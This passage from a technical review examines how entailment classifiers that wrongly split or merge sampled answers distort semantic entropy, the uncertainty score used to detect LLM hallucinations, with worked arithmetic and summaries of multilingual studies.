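Another possible trigger is a name that the classifier barely represents. Some tokenizers replace text outside their vocabulary with a single placeholder. If two different names in an unsupported script both become that placeholder, the classifier receives identical inputs and cannot tell the answers apart. This might happen with mBERT and Odia. A tokenizer that falls back on single bytes keeps the two names distinct, but the classifier may still have learned too little about those bytes to treat the names as different.

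Over-merging also occurs in English. Kaur, Samplawski and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI*, give two examples from Kuhn's method. When the question was what "The Old Lady of Threadneedle Street" is, the method grouped "A nickname; what was it really?" with "Bank of England". The other question was whether a character in a story had answered someone, and the 20 samples included "Yes", "No", "He didn't" and "He did, only not directly". The group for "Yes" contained several responses with a different meaning. Kaur and colleagues report similar results on other questions but give no error rate.

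Relying on one representative per group may cause wrong merges, since a single false match is enough to admit an answer. The harm from a false match depends on the grouping algorithm. Suppose seven answers name the Danube, three name the Rhine, and the classifier falsely matches 2% of Danube–Rhine pairs. If a Danube answer comes first, an algorithm that uses one representative per group compares each Rhine answer with that Danube answer. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%. In most such cases, only one answer would be misplaced, and the other two would still form a Rhine group.

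However, if the three Rhine answers have identical wording, they all pass or all fail, so one mistaken judgement merges the two groups completely. The chance of this is only 2%, but the damage is greater.

Treating chains of matches as one group stops the order of the answers from mattering, but it also makes over-merging much more likely. There are 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of a Danube answer and a Rhine answer, and a false match on any of them joins all ten answers. At the same 2% error rate, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.98²¹, or about 35%.

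### Possible causes in different languages

Some of the likely causes of these errors have been measured, mostly in English. Others are only hypotheses based on how the classifiers work.

| Cause | Example | Likely error | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added detail | "Paris" and a long sentence about Paris | splitting | measured in English |
| Answer partly in English | "Ujerumani" and "Germany" | splitting | lower accuracy measured on mixed-language test pairs; effect on groups is a hypothesis |
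| Different scripts or spellings | Serbian "Beograd" and "Београд" | splitting | hypothesis |
| Inflection | Zulu "iTheku" (Durban) and "eThekwini" (in Durban) | splitting | hypothesis |
| Similar wording, different fact | "in 1989" and "in 1998" | merging | weakness with numbers measured in English; effect on groups is a hypothesis |
| Quantifier words | "all" and "most" | merging | individual errors documented; effect on groups is a hypothesis |
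| Names outside the vocabulary | two different names in Odia | merging | hypothesis |

The best evidence is for errors caused by added detail. Besides the pairs of very different length described earlier, Hoche and colleagues compared 1,000 correct full-sentence answers with the bare reference answers, such as "The capital of France is Paris." with "Paris". Entailment classifiers gave these pairs a mean similarity of 0.27. Hoche and colleagues attribute this to training on MNLI, whose well-formed sentences do not prepare a classifier for fragments. Classifiers for other languages mostly learn from MNLI or translations of it, so they probably share the weakness, but the measurement covers only English.

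This cause would also affect languages unequally if models vary the length of their answers more in some languages than in others. For example, a model that sometimes fails to follow an instruction to answer briefly in Yoruba would produce more pairs of answers with different lengths, which classifiers handle badly. The classifier could then split more answers in Yoruba than in English, even if it were equally accurate in both languages on any given pair.

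In *MIA 2022 Shared Task* (2022), a competition for question-answering systems in 16 languages, native speakers examined predictions that matched none of the reference answers. For Arabic, Japanese and Chinese, some of these predictions were correct but in another language. The native speakers also found predictions in the right language that meant the same as the reference answer but used a name or wording it didn't list. These findings don't directly concern entailment classifiers, but they show that a model's answers contain the kinds of variation a classifier would need to recognise.

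A multilingual encoder trained on plenty of Serbian text will have encountered "Beograd" and its Cyrillic form "Београд" in similar contexts, and may well treat them alike. It has less chance to learn the transliteration of a name that appears only a few times in its training text, such as that of a village or a minor politician. Inflection can also make two forms of a name hard to match. The Zulu locative changes both ends of the word for Durban, so the two forms share few fragments. Whether a classifier treats them as the same city probably depends on how much Zulu text its encoder was trained on.

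Quantifiers are words such as "all", "most" and "few", and languages divide up their meanings differently. *Generalized Quantifiers as a Source of Error in Multilingual NLU Benchmarks* (2022) studies the errors they cause in several tasks, including cross-lingual entailment, and gives an example in which XLM-R labels a neutral pair as entailment. Such errors should matter little when the answer is a name or a date, but they could matter for medical or legal questions, where "most patients recover" and "all patients recover" are different answers.

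Researchers could test most of these hypotheses with little effort. For transliteration, they would need only a list of names with accepted spelling variants and a set of question templates. They could then count how often each classifier fails to match variants of the same name and how often it matches two different names.

### Stricter and looser matching rules

A developer can also change the rule that uses the classifier's labels to decide whether two answers belong in the same group. The strict two-way rule helps prevent over-merging but increases over-splitting. A looser rule groups two answers if either one entails the other. Kaur and colleagues use a version of this rule that takes the larger of the two entailment probabilities. They justify it with two answers about the capital of France, one that says "Paris" and another that adds that Paris is romantic and has more than 2,000 years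 of history. The long answer entails the short one but not the reverse, so the strict rule separates them even though they agree on the capital.

Suppose the classifier recognises 75% of true entailments and falsely reports entailment 5% of the time, with independent errors in the two directions.

| Rule | Answers with the same meaning pass | Answers with different meanings pass |
|---|---|---|
| Both directions are entailment | 56% | 0.25% |
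| At least one direction is entailment | 94% | 9.75% |

The looser rule nearly eliminates missed matches but makes false matches 39 times as common. The strict rule's false-match rate is probably higher than 0.25%, however, because when two answers share most of their words, a false entailment caused by that overlap in one direction is likely to occur in the other too.

The looser rule can also merge different answers when the classifier makes no errors. For example, "France" and "Germany" both entail "a European country". If "a European country" comes first, the looser rule puts all three in one group, even though France and Germany are different answers. The strict rule can't do this when the labels are correct, because two-way entailment is transitive.

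Added detail can matter, as in an example from the prompt that Tjandra and colleagues use to teach a language model to judge entailment. The question is whom Simple Simon met on his way to the fair. One answer is a pie-man, and the other is a pie-man, a horse, a cow and a fox. The prompt labels the direction from the first answer to the second neutral, so the strict rule separates them. This is right, because the extra animals are invented. A rule that accepts entailment in either direction would merge the correct answer with the partly false one. The additions in the Paris example were harmless, but entailment labels can't distinguish harmless additions from false ones.

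A compromise is to require that neither direction is a contradiction. For claims from biographies, Farquhar and colleagues also required at least one direction to be entailment. Their rule merges the long and short answers about Paris, and it separates "Danube" from "Rhine" if the classifier recognises the contradiction in either direction. Like the rule that accepts entailment in either direction, it merges "France" with "a European country".

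How well this compromise works depends on how well the classifier recognises contradictions, which benchmark accuracy doesn't measure separately. In the test by Artetxe and colleagues, XLM-R chose neutral more often in other languages than in English. If some of those neutral labels replace contradictions between sampled answers, a rule that relies on contradiction to separate answers will group together more answers with different meanings.

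In the extreme case, a classifier can't process the language and labels every pair of answers neutral. The strict rule would then put all ten answers in separate groups, making the model look maximally uncertain. Farquhar's version would also separate them, because it requires at least one entailment. Without that condition, a rule that required only the absence of contradiction would put all ten in one group, making the model look perfectly certain.

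Kaur and colleagues change the algorithm as well as the rule. They compare a new answer with every member of a group and average the results, which limits the effect of one false match. The answer joins the group with the highest average unless that average is below a threshold of 0.5 / (0.5 + k), where k is the number of groups so far. The threshold falls from 0.33 with one group to 0.20 with two and 0.14 with three, so joining becomes easier as the number of groups grows. This should reduce splitting but could encourage merging.

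Averaging reduces the dependence on order but does not remove it. In the World Cup example, suppose the classifier gives a probability of 1 to the pairs it matches and 0 to the pair "Germany" and "Ujerumani". Four of the six orders then produce one group, compared with two orders under the original algorithm. The answers still form two groups if "Ujerumani (Germany)" comes last.

With GPT-4 judging correctness, Kaur and colleagues' method raised the AUROC of length-normalised semantic entropy, averaged over two language models, from 0.853 to 0.880 on CoQA and from 0.952 to 0.958 on TriviaQA. Both datasets are in English. The method changes the matching rule, the comparison with group members and the threshold together, so we can't tell from these results whether taking the larger of the two probabilities helped by itself.

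### Comparing the groups with human judgement

Kuhn's accuracy figures come from hand-labelled pairs and don't separate missed matches from false ones. A more direct test is to compare the program's groups with a person's grouping of the same answers. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) did this in English in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. GPT-4-turbo wrote questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth", and a human annotator reduced them to 131. GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and the annotator sorted the answers by meaning.

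McCabe and colleagues report three measures, all of which equal 1 when the two groupings agree perfectly:

- Pairwise agreement (PA) is the share of answer pairs that the program and the annotator treat alike, either both putting the two answers together or both separating them.
- The Fowlkes–Mallows index (FMI) considers only pairs that at least one of them put together. It is the square root of precision times recall, where precision is the share of the program's matches that the annotator also made, and recall is the share of the annotator's matches that the program found.
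- Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much knowing an answer's group in one grouping reveals about its group in the other.

They tested two-way entailment with a DeBERTa classifier and with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They also tested methods that group answers by the distance between their sentence embeddings, vectors that represent their meaning. DBSCAN and HDBSCAN are two such methods. In DBSCAN, the radius sets how close two answers must be to be linked.

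| Method | FMI, several meanings | NMI, several meanings | PA, several meanings | FMI, one meaning | NMI, one meaning | PA, one meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment, GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Two-way entailment, DeBERTa | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Embeddings, DBSCAN, radius 0.075 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Embeddings, DBSCAN, radius 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
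| Embeddings, HDBSCAN | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.60 |

On questions where the annotator saw several meanings, the small DeBERTa classifier agreed with the annotator on 85% of pairs, about as often as the much larger GPT-4o-mini. The disagreements on the other 15% could split groups, merge them, or do some of each. DeBERTa reached 85% without seeing the questions, which is surprising given the usual advice to put the question before each answer. The table has no result for DeBERTa with the questions included, so we can't tell whether including them would have helped.

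On questions where the annotator saw only one meaning, every disagreement with the annotator must be an over-split. If the annotations are taken at face value, DeBERTa separated 11% of pairs that belonged together. Only five or six stray answers among 100 are enough to produce that figure, since even one stray separates 99 pairs.

But the figures for answers that all have one meaning are puzzling, because a larger radius makes DBSCAN link more answers, so agreement should approach 1. Instead, agreement falls from 0.79 to 0.76 and NMI from 0.60 to 0.25. These columns may include other questions, or the program may handle isolated answers in an unexpected way. The figures for answers with several meanings are easier to trust, although they also depend on one annotator and one small set of questions.

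The closest multilingual counterpart, *Claim2Vec* (Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2026), uses sentence embeddings to group claims that fact-checkers have examined, rather than answers sampled from a model, and counts both kinds of error. Two of its three datasets have about 1,200 claims each, in 22 and 36 languages, and come from existing collections of matched claims. The third is far larger, but language models labelled its pairs and the reference groups come from chains of matches, so a false match by those models could have merged two groups in the reference itself.

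With BGE-M3, a general-purpose multilingual embedding model, splits outnumbered false merges in every dataset. The harder of the two small datasets had 146 splits and 48 false merges, and fine-tuning the model on pairs of matching claims reduced these to 83 and 37. In one example, BGE-M3 separated a claim in Serbo-Croatian from equivalent claims in Spanish and English. Fine-tuning helped most with groups that contained several languages, which suggests the original model had trouble matching claims across languages. The balance between splits and merges also depends on the distance at which the algorithm stops joining groups, so entailment classifiers may not show the same pattern.

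The errors varied by language even after fine-tuning. Error rates were consistently lower in languages such as Arabic, English, French and Spanish, and higher in languages such as Macedonian, Croatian and Hebrew. Errors on Azerbaijani claims were mostly splits, while those on Korean, Russian, Sinhala, Tamil and Thai claims were mostly false merges. Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga suggest that the languages with high error rates had less training text. That can't be the full explanation, because Dutch and Danish also had high error rates. Some of the differences may be noise, since the small datasets average only 33 to 54 claims per language. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a weak model always splits too much, or that one matching rule will suit every language.

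A test like McCabe's in Swahili or Urdu could be small. A native speaker could sort 1,000 short texts, ten answers to each of 100 questions, and a second person could sort some of them to check how far people agree.

Translating an existing English set instead, such as the hand-labelled pairs that Kuhn and colleagues released with their code, could make some labels wrong, as happened with some XNLI pairs. A translated set would also lack the spelling variants, inflected forms and English words that a model produces when it answers in the target language, and these may cause the errors.

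## What split and merged groups do to the uncertainty score

Over-splitting can't lower semantic entropy, and over-merging can't raise it. This is true for any language and classifier because of how entropy is calculated. The practical harm is harder to predict because it depends on which questions the errors affect and whether a developer uses the score to rank questions or compares it with a fixed threshold. The examples below use the discrete score with ten answers per question and hypothetical group sizes, so they illustrate the arithmetic and do not measure any real classifier.

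### Why splits raise the score and merges lower it

Claude Shannon introduced the entropy formula in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). One of his requirements was that a choice should have the same total uncertainty whether someone makes it in one step or two. For example, three options might have probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. We can first choose between the first option and the other two, which is an even chance with an entropy of 0.69 nats. Half the time, we then have to choose between the other two, whose probabilities are now 2/3 and 1/3, and this choice has an entropy of 0.64 nats. The total is 0.69 + ½ × 0.64 = 1.01 nats, the same as the entropy of choosing among all three at once.

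Many textbooks call this property the chain rule. Baez, Fritz and Leinster (2011), in *A Characterization of Entropy in Terms of Information Loss*, call its general form strong additivity. Applied to groups of answers, it reads:

H(fine groups) = H(coarse groups) + Σ P(c) × H(fine groups within c)

The sum runs over the coarse groups, and P(c) is the share of answers in coarse group c. Entropy is never negative, so dividing groups more finely can't lower the score. If a classifier only errs by splitting groups, the coarse groups are the true meanings, and the score is either correct or too high. If it only errs by merging them, the fine groups are the true meanings, and the score is either correct or too low.

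Suppose all ten answers to the question about Vienna's river name the Danube. The correct score is 0, but a classifier that splits the answers into groups of seven, two and one raises it to 0.80 nats, the same score as in the earlier example where the model named three different rivers. If five answers name the Danube and five the Rhine, the correct score is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but a classifier that merges the two groups reduces it to 0.

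The effect of a split also depends on the size of the group. Separating one answer from a group of ten adds 0.33 nats, but separating one from a group of four adds 0.22, because that smaller group holds only 40% of the answers.

The same rule applies to the probability-weighted score of Farquhar and colleagues, with each answer's normalised probability in place of its share of the samples. It does not apply to the estimate in the 2023 paper, which is the unweighted average of −ln p over the groups. For example, if two groups have probabilities 0.98 and 0.02, splitting the larger one into equal halves lowers the estimate from 1.97 to 1.78.

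### When a classifier both splits and merges

Shannon also showed that the uncertainty about two things together equals the uncertainty about one of them plus the remaining uncertainty about the other. Let T be an answer's true meaning and G the group in which the program puts it. Applying the rule in both orders and subtracting gives the error in the score:

H(G) − H(T) = H(G given T) − H(T given G)

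The first term on the right measures splitting by how unpredictable the group remains once we know the true meaning. The second measures merging by how unpredictable the true meaning remains once we know the group. The score is too high if the first term is larger and too low if the second is larger.

| True meanings | What the program does | Correct score | Program's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Danube, 5 Rhine | gives one Danube answer its own group | 0.69 | 0.94 |
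| 5 Danube, 5 Rhine | puts one Danube answer with the Rhine answers | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 6 Danube, 4 Rhine | puts two Danube answers with the Rhine answers | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 7 Danube, 2 Rhine, 1 Elbe | splits Danube into 5 and 2, merges Rhine and Elbe | 0.80 | 1.03 |

In the third row, the score is exactly right even though two of the ten answers are in the wrong group, so a plausible score doesn't show that the groups are correct. The first two rows show that putting an answer in a group of its own can change the score far more than putting it in the wrong existing group.

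### When errors change the ranking

If splitting raised every score in a language by the same amount, the AUROC for that language would not change. But the rise can't be uniform, because the score for ten answers can't exceed 2.30 nats. A question whose answers all agree starts at 0 and can rise by the full 2.30, while one whose answers fall into groups of 4, 3, 2 and 1 starts at 1.28 and can rise by only 1.02.

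Splitting therefore tends to narrow the gap between sure and unsure questions. The sure question's score rises from 0 to 0.80 nats when the classifier splits its answers 7/2/1, and the unsure question's score rises from 1.28 to 1.70 when its answers are split 3/2/2/1/1/1. The gap shrinks from 1.28 to 0.89 nats, but the unsure question still scores higher. The ranking reverses only if the classifier splits the sure question's answers much more, for example into 3/2/1/1/1/1/1, which scores 1.83.

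AUROC falls when such reversals give correct answers higher uncertainty scores than wrong ones. Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy in English. If splitting raised the scores of a random tenth of the correct answers above those of every wrong answer, all comparisons between that tenth and the wrong answers would be misranked, and the AUROC would drop to 0.9 × 0.79 = 0.71. That would cancel most of the advantage of semantic entropy over entropy on word sequences.

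Merging has a similar effect on wrong answers. Suppose it reduces the score of a random tenth of them to 0, and half of the correct answers also score 0. A tie counts as half a win, so the affected wrong answers have a win rate of 0.25 against correct answers. The AUROC falls from 0.79 to 0.9 × 0.79 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.74.

Grouping errors can also raise the AUROC. Questions about obscure people may be hard for both the language model and the classifier. If the model repeats the same wrong name in several spellings and the classifier splits them, the uncertainty score rises on a question the model got wrong. Splitting refusals may have the same effect. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which language models grouped short factual answers with about 94% accuracy, and the most common error was splitting wordy refusals. If a test counts refusals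 as wrong, those splits make the score look better at detecting errors. A more accurate classifier could then have a lower AUROC, so AUROC is an unreliable measure of grouping quality.

Some evidence suggests that comparison errors affect rankings as well as the overall level of the scores. Hoche and colleagues replaced the component that compares answers in several existing formulas, which they left otherwise unchanged. Results improved in 120 of 126 settings, and the best combination averaged an AUROC of 0.76, against 0.68 for the strongest existing method. Correcting a uniform shift in the scores could not have produced this gain. However, their training pulled correct answers together and pushed wrong answers away from them, so the new component may also have learned some cues to correctness. Hoche and colleagues maintain that it groups answers that agree, whether or not they are right.

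The effect of wrong merges is less clear. *Anchor and Check* includes an audit of 200 pairs of English answers that a small entailment classifier had merged, and 8% of the merges were clearly wrong. The study did not test how these merges affected each uncertainty score.

### What happens at a fixed threshold

Suppose a developer tests a system in English and sets it to abstain whenever the score exceeds 0.7 nats. With correct groups, the system answers the question it is sure about (score 0) and declines the one it is unsure about (score 1.28). In another language, the classifier splits the ten answers to the first question into groups of 7, 2 and 1. This raises the score to 0.80, so the system abstains even though all ten answers agree.

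A few errors can push the score past this threshold. Two misplaced answers in groups of their own bring it to 0.64, and a third brings it to 0.94. But if the same three answers form a single false group, the score is only 0.61 and the system still answers.

Over-merging has the opposite effect. When a model's answers fall into three groups of 4/3/3, the score is 1.09 and the system abstains. If the classifier merges the first two groups, the score falls to 0.61 and the system gives an answer it should have withheld. The correct score for the merged 5/5 question, 0.69, is already just below the threshold, so merging doesn't change the decision, but a user who sees the score would now think the model was certain.

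Needless abstentions are easier to notice than confident errors, because a developer can count how often the system declines to answer in each language without knowing which answers are right. To find confident errors, someone has to check the answers the system gave.

The usual evaluations don't reveal a badly placed threshold because they depend only on how questions are ranked by uncertainty. This is true of both AUROC and the accuracy that Farquhar and colleagues compute after discarding the most uncertain questions. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) describes semantic entropy as a strong ranking signal but a coarse estimate of absolute probability.

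Grewal, Bonilla and Bui (2024), in *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings*, argue that two-way entailment overestimates uncertainty. They tested three models on questions people had typed into a search engine. For each method, they chose the threshold that maximized the difference between the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers accepted. At these thresholds, semantic entropy accepted 56–67% of the correct answers, and a score based on sentence embeddings accepted 74–78%.

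These figures don't clearly show that the scores were inflated, because each method had its own threshold, which would have offset any uniform inflation. The embedding score also accepted more of the wrong answers, 22–33% compared with 17–23% for the other method, so its net advantage was only three to seven percentage points. That advantage could arise because the classifier splits some correct answers more than others, but other differences between the two methods could also explain it.

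A separate threshold for each language would correct a simple shift in scores. In the example above, a threshold of 1.5 in the second language would accept the question the model is sure about, at 0.80, and reject the one it is unsure about, at 1.70. To find that threshold, a developer needs questions in that language with known answers. A developer without them could reject the same percentage of questions in every language, but this would let through too many errors in languages where the model is less accurate.

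The closest large measurement is of classifier confidence, not semantic entropy. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three commercial systems identify the intent of 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages. Requests went to a person if the system's confidence was below 0.9. One system handled 59% of the English requests automatically, but 36% of the Swahili ones. Among requests that a system classified correctly in both English and another language, the English version passed the threshold 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more often on average.

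Yao and colleagues then fitted a threshold for each language, aiming for a 5% error rate among the requests handled automatically. On requests not used in the fitting, the share handled automatically was still 17.3 to 18.9 percentage points higher in English than in the average other language. Lower accuracy outside English explains part of this gap, because a less accurate system has fewer correct answers to accept at a given error rate. The systems' confidence curves also differed between languages, which changing the threshold can't fix. Semantic entropy could have the same problem if the classifier's errors change the ranking of questions as well as the level of their scores.

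### Why scores pooled across languages mislead

The simplest way to get a single AUROC for a multilingual test set is to combine the questions from all languages. This compares wrong answers in one language with correct answers in another, even if the classifier splits far more answers in one language than in the other.

For example, suppose every correct English answer scores 0 and every wrong one 0.69. In Swahili, splitting raises these scores to 0.80 for correct answers and 1.70 for wrong ones. The AUROC is 1 within each language. If the pooled set contains equal numbers of all four kinds of answer, its AUROC is only 0.75, because every wrong English answer scores below every correct Swahili one.

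Pooling languages can also make a useless score look good. Suppose a model answers 80% of English questions and 40% of Swahili questions correctly, and the score is no better than guessing within either language. If splitting puts every Swahili score above every English score, the pooled AUROC with equal numbers of questions is 0.71, only because Swahili has both higher scores and more wrong answers.

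Average scores have the same weakness. Mean semantic entropy may be higher in Swahili because the model is less sure of its answers, because the classifier more often splits answers that mean the same thing, or for both reasons. Separating these causes requires checking the groups themselves.

### Small samples push the score down

With only ten answers, the discrete score also has an error in the opposite direction. McCabe and colleagues found that it is usually too low because ten answers miss some of the meanings the model could produce. In their example, a model's second most common meaning is half as likely as the first, the third is a third as likely as the first, and so on. If such a model has more than four possible meanings, they expect ten answers to miss at least one.

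The size of the error depends on the number of possible meanings. The table shows the average discrete score over many samples of ten, assuming perfect grouping and equally likely meanings.

| Possible meanings | True entropy | Average score from ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.77 |

This sampling error can't cancel the effect of over-splitting on sure questions, whose scores splitting can raise most. A sure question has only one meaning to find, so its sampling error is zero. For an unsure question, the sampling error lowers the score. Both errors therefore narrow the gap between the two kinds of question. If splitting raises the sure question's score to 0.80 and small samples lower the ten-meaning question's average score to 1.77, the gap falls from 2.30 to 0.97 nats. Splitting some of the second question's answers would widen the gap again,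 but only by accident.

Drawing more answers reduces the sampling error, but a classifier that can't match two common wordings will keep separating them. If the two errors happened to cancel out with ten answers, they would no longer do so with fifty.

The sampling error also varies between question sets, so a developer could not correct for it by subtracting a constant. McCabe and colleagues compared scores from ten answers with probability-weighted semantic entropy from 100 answers, using five models and four English question sets. The root mean squared error was about 0.3 to 0.8 on HotpotQA, which has general-knowledge questions, and 1.3 to 1.4 on BioASQ, which has biomedical questions that can have several correct answers.

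The same entailment classifier formed the groups in the 100-answer reference, so the measured error is relative to the classifier's groups, which may differ from the true meanings. If the classifier created false groups, a sample of 100 would contain more of them than a sample of ten, and the smaller sample would appear to miss meanings that don't exist. McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that many missed matches could make the final score too high, even though the entropy formula itself tends to underestimate entropy.

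### How false groups mislead the correction

Statisticians have long corrected for unseen categories, especially ecologists who estimate how many species a survey has missed. The main clue is the number of singletons, the categories that appear exactly once. If many species appear only once, the survey has probably missed others. A standard estimate of coverage, the share of the total probability that belongs to the observed categories, is:

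C = 1 − (number of singletons / number of observations)

The Chao–Shen estimator, which McCabe and colleagues tested on language models, uses this coverage to correct the entropy:

H = −Σ C pᵢ ln(C pᵢ) / [1 − (1 − C pᵢ)ⁿ]

Here pᵢ is a group's share of the n answers. Multiplying by C reserves some probability for unseen meanings. The denominator is the chance that a group with that probability would appear in the sample at least once, so dividing by it gives more weight to rare groups.

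The correction works if each singleton has a meaning that no other answer shares. An entailment classifier that fails to match an unusual spelling or an inflected name also creates a singleton, which the correction counts as evidence of further unseen meanings. In each row below, all ten answers have the same meaning, so the correct score is 0.

| False groups | Singletons | Estimated coverage | Discrete score | Corrected score |
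|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7/3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 7/2/1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 7/1/1/1 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.94 | 1.43 |
| ten groups of one | 10 | 0 | 2.30 | undefined |

The correction barely changes the score when the three stray answers form one group, but adds about 0.5 nats when each forms its own group. The last row shows what a classifier that labels every pair neutral would produce. In that case, the estimated coverage is zero and the formula fails.

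McCabe and colleagues avoid the breakdown with a hybrid method. If every answer is in its own group, the method estimates the number of meanings from the classifier's entailment probabilities. But those probabilities come from the same classifier that failed to match the answers, so the method offers little protection in a language the classifier handles badly.

In the English tests, the hybrid correction detected wrong answers better than the plain discrete score, but its estimate was occasionally too high. For three questions, one model produced only two meanings in 100 answers, and the rarer one happened to appear among the first ten. The corrected estimate was about ten times the reference value or more. A single misclassified answer would look the same as a rare meaning that appeared early.

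In *SENECA*, McCabe and Huang (2026) propose an estimator for small samples. It was more accurate than most alternatives in simulations with ten observations, and it remains defined when every observation is in its own group. They also found that the corrections with the least bias tend to vary most from sample to sample, which matters when a system must decide on a single question. But their method also takes the group labels as given, so it can't distinguish a rare meaning from a common one that the classifier failed to recognise.

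Microbiologists have a similar problem, because DNA sequencing errors create sequences that look like new species. Chiu and Chao addressed it in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* (2016). According to *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data* (2025), their method assumes that the numbers of species seen two, three and four times are reliable, and uses them to estimate how many singletons, or species seen only once, there should be. The 2025 study applied this method to insect data and then removed surplus singletons at random.

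The method would be hard to use on ten sampled answers. The insect researchers had to adjust it because sparse data sometimes produced negative results, and ten answers provide far less data than a DNA survey. Its main assumption is also doubtful here because a language model often repeats its wording. A classifier that misreads one phrase can therefore create a false group of two or three answers, which the method would count as real.

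## What tests in languages other than English have found

The most direct way to measure the entailment classifier's effect in another language is to keep a model's sampled answers and their correctness labels fixed and change only the classifier. Any change in AUROC would then come from how the classifier groups the answers. A limited search found no study that did this outside English. In the available multilingual tests, changing the language also changes the quality of the answers, the difficulty of comparing them and the accuracy of the labels. But some of these tests use an entailment classifier and others don't, which helps narrow down where the losses come from.

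### Biographies in 19 languages

Kang, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2024), in *Comparing Hallucination Detection Methods for Multilingual Generation*, tested BLOOMZ-mt, then the largest open multilingual language model. They chose 500 people with Wikipedia articles in 19 languages and asked the model for five biographies of each person in each language, or 2,500 per language.

The researchers used an entailment classifier to score each generated biography in two ways. The sample-based score measures how well the model's other biographies of the same person support it, and the reference-based score measures how well the person's Wikipedia article supports it. The researchers did not group the biographies or calculate semantic entropy. However, a strong correlation between the two scores would suggest that agreement between samples is a reasonable guide to accuracy, and semantic entropy relies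 on the same assumption.

The correlation was 0.55 in English and 0.05 in Korean. The table shows a selection of languages. Its numbers of usable texts are estimates based on how often BLOOMZ-mt produced recognisable text and how often that text was in the right language.

| Language | Correlation | Usable texts (estimate) | Labelled pairs in the classifier's training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.56 | 2,300 | yes |
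| English | 0.55 | 2,400 | yes |
| German | 0.50 | 70 | yes |
| Japanese | 0.37 | 500 | no |
| Thai | 0.36 | 1,800 | yes |
| Russian | 0.16 | 700 | yes |
| Korean | 0.05 | 100 | no |
| Romanian | 0.00 | 50 | no |

Kang and colleagues conclude that detection depends on the resources available in each language, including the quality of entailment models. Their results for Russian and Japanese don't fit this well. Their classifier, a large XLM-R, had trained on labelled pairs in Russian but not in Japanese, yet the correlation was higher in Japanese. BLOOMZ-mt wrote very little when prompted in Russian, averaging 10 tokens per attempt compared with 78 in English, so the weaker correlation in Russian may be due to the texts rather than the classifier.

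Seven of the 19 languages had fewer than 100 usable texts, so their correlations are imprecise. Even if we treat the texts as independent, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.30 to 0.66 for German and −0.15 to 0.25 for Korean. The correlation is therefore clearly lower in Korean than in English, but it may not be lower than in Russian.

Both scores also come from the same classifier, whose errors can weaken or strengthen the correlation. Errors that occur at random in each comparison weaken it. But if the classifier underrates certain kinds of sentence, it will do so whether it compares them with the other samples or with Wikipedia, which strengthens the correlation without making either score more accurate.

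Determining which score failed requires human judgement, which Kang and colleagues had only for English and Chinese. In those languages, the share of facts that Wikipedia supported had a correlation of 0.49 with the reference-based entailment score and 0.31 with the sample-based one. Sample-based measures of word overlap reached at most 0.14. So in these two languages, which have plenty of training data, comparing samples by entailment worked better than comparing their words. For Korean, we don't know whether the sample-based score, the reference-based score, or both failed.

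### Semantic entropy without an entailment classifier

In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) calculated semantic entropy in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. They tested two Mistral models (7 and 24 billion parameters) and two LLaMA models (8 and 70 billion). For each question, they drew 20 answers at temperature 1 and used the semantic entropy of those answers to predict whether a separate answer at temperature 0 was correct.

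They converted each answer into a sentence embedding with LaBSE, a multilingual encoder, and grouped answers whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.75, instead of using an entailment classifier. Native speakers helped choose this threshold, which was the same for every language.

Three of the five tasks ask for a capital, a country or an official language. Datta and colleagues created them by translating English facts with GPT-4o-mini. The capitals include obscure ones, such as the seats of American counties. The other two tasks, which had no Urdu version, are multiple-choice questions on STEM subjects and the humanities. The models answered these with a letter and a short explanation. The table gives the AUROC of semantic entropy, averaged over the four models, with the share of correct answers in brackets.

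| Task | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 0.71 (77%) | 0.64 (64%) | 0.59 (32%) | 0.61 (28%) | 0.59 (26%) |
| Countries | 0.77 (78%) | 0.68 (51%) | 0.70 (34%) | 0.70 (28%) | 0.70 (27%) |
| Official languages | 0.68 (81%) | 0.66 (74%) | 0.69 (41%) | 0.66 (31%) | 0.69 (38%) |
| STEM | 0.62 (61%) | 0.63 (54%) | 0.57 (42%) | 0.56 (42%) | – |
| Humanities | 0.61 (66%) | 0.62 (56%) | 0.57 (46%) | 0.56 (42%) | – |

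On questions about capitals, AUROC fell by 0.10 to 0.12 in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The test used no entailment classifier, so a classifier can't have caused the drop. On questions about countries, the lowest result was in German, which has far more training data than the three South Asian languages. On questions about official languages, the scores in Hindi and Urdu were about as good as in English. Semantic entropy therefore does not always perform worse in languages with fewer resources.

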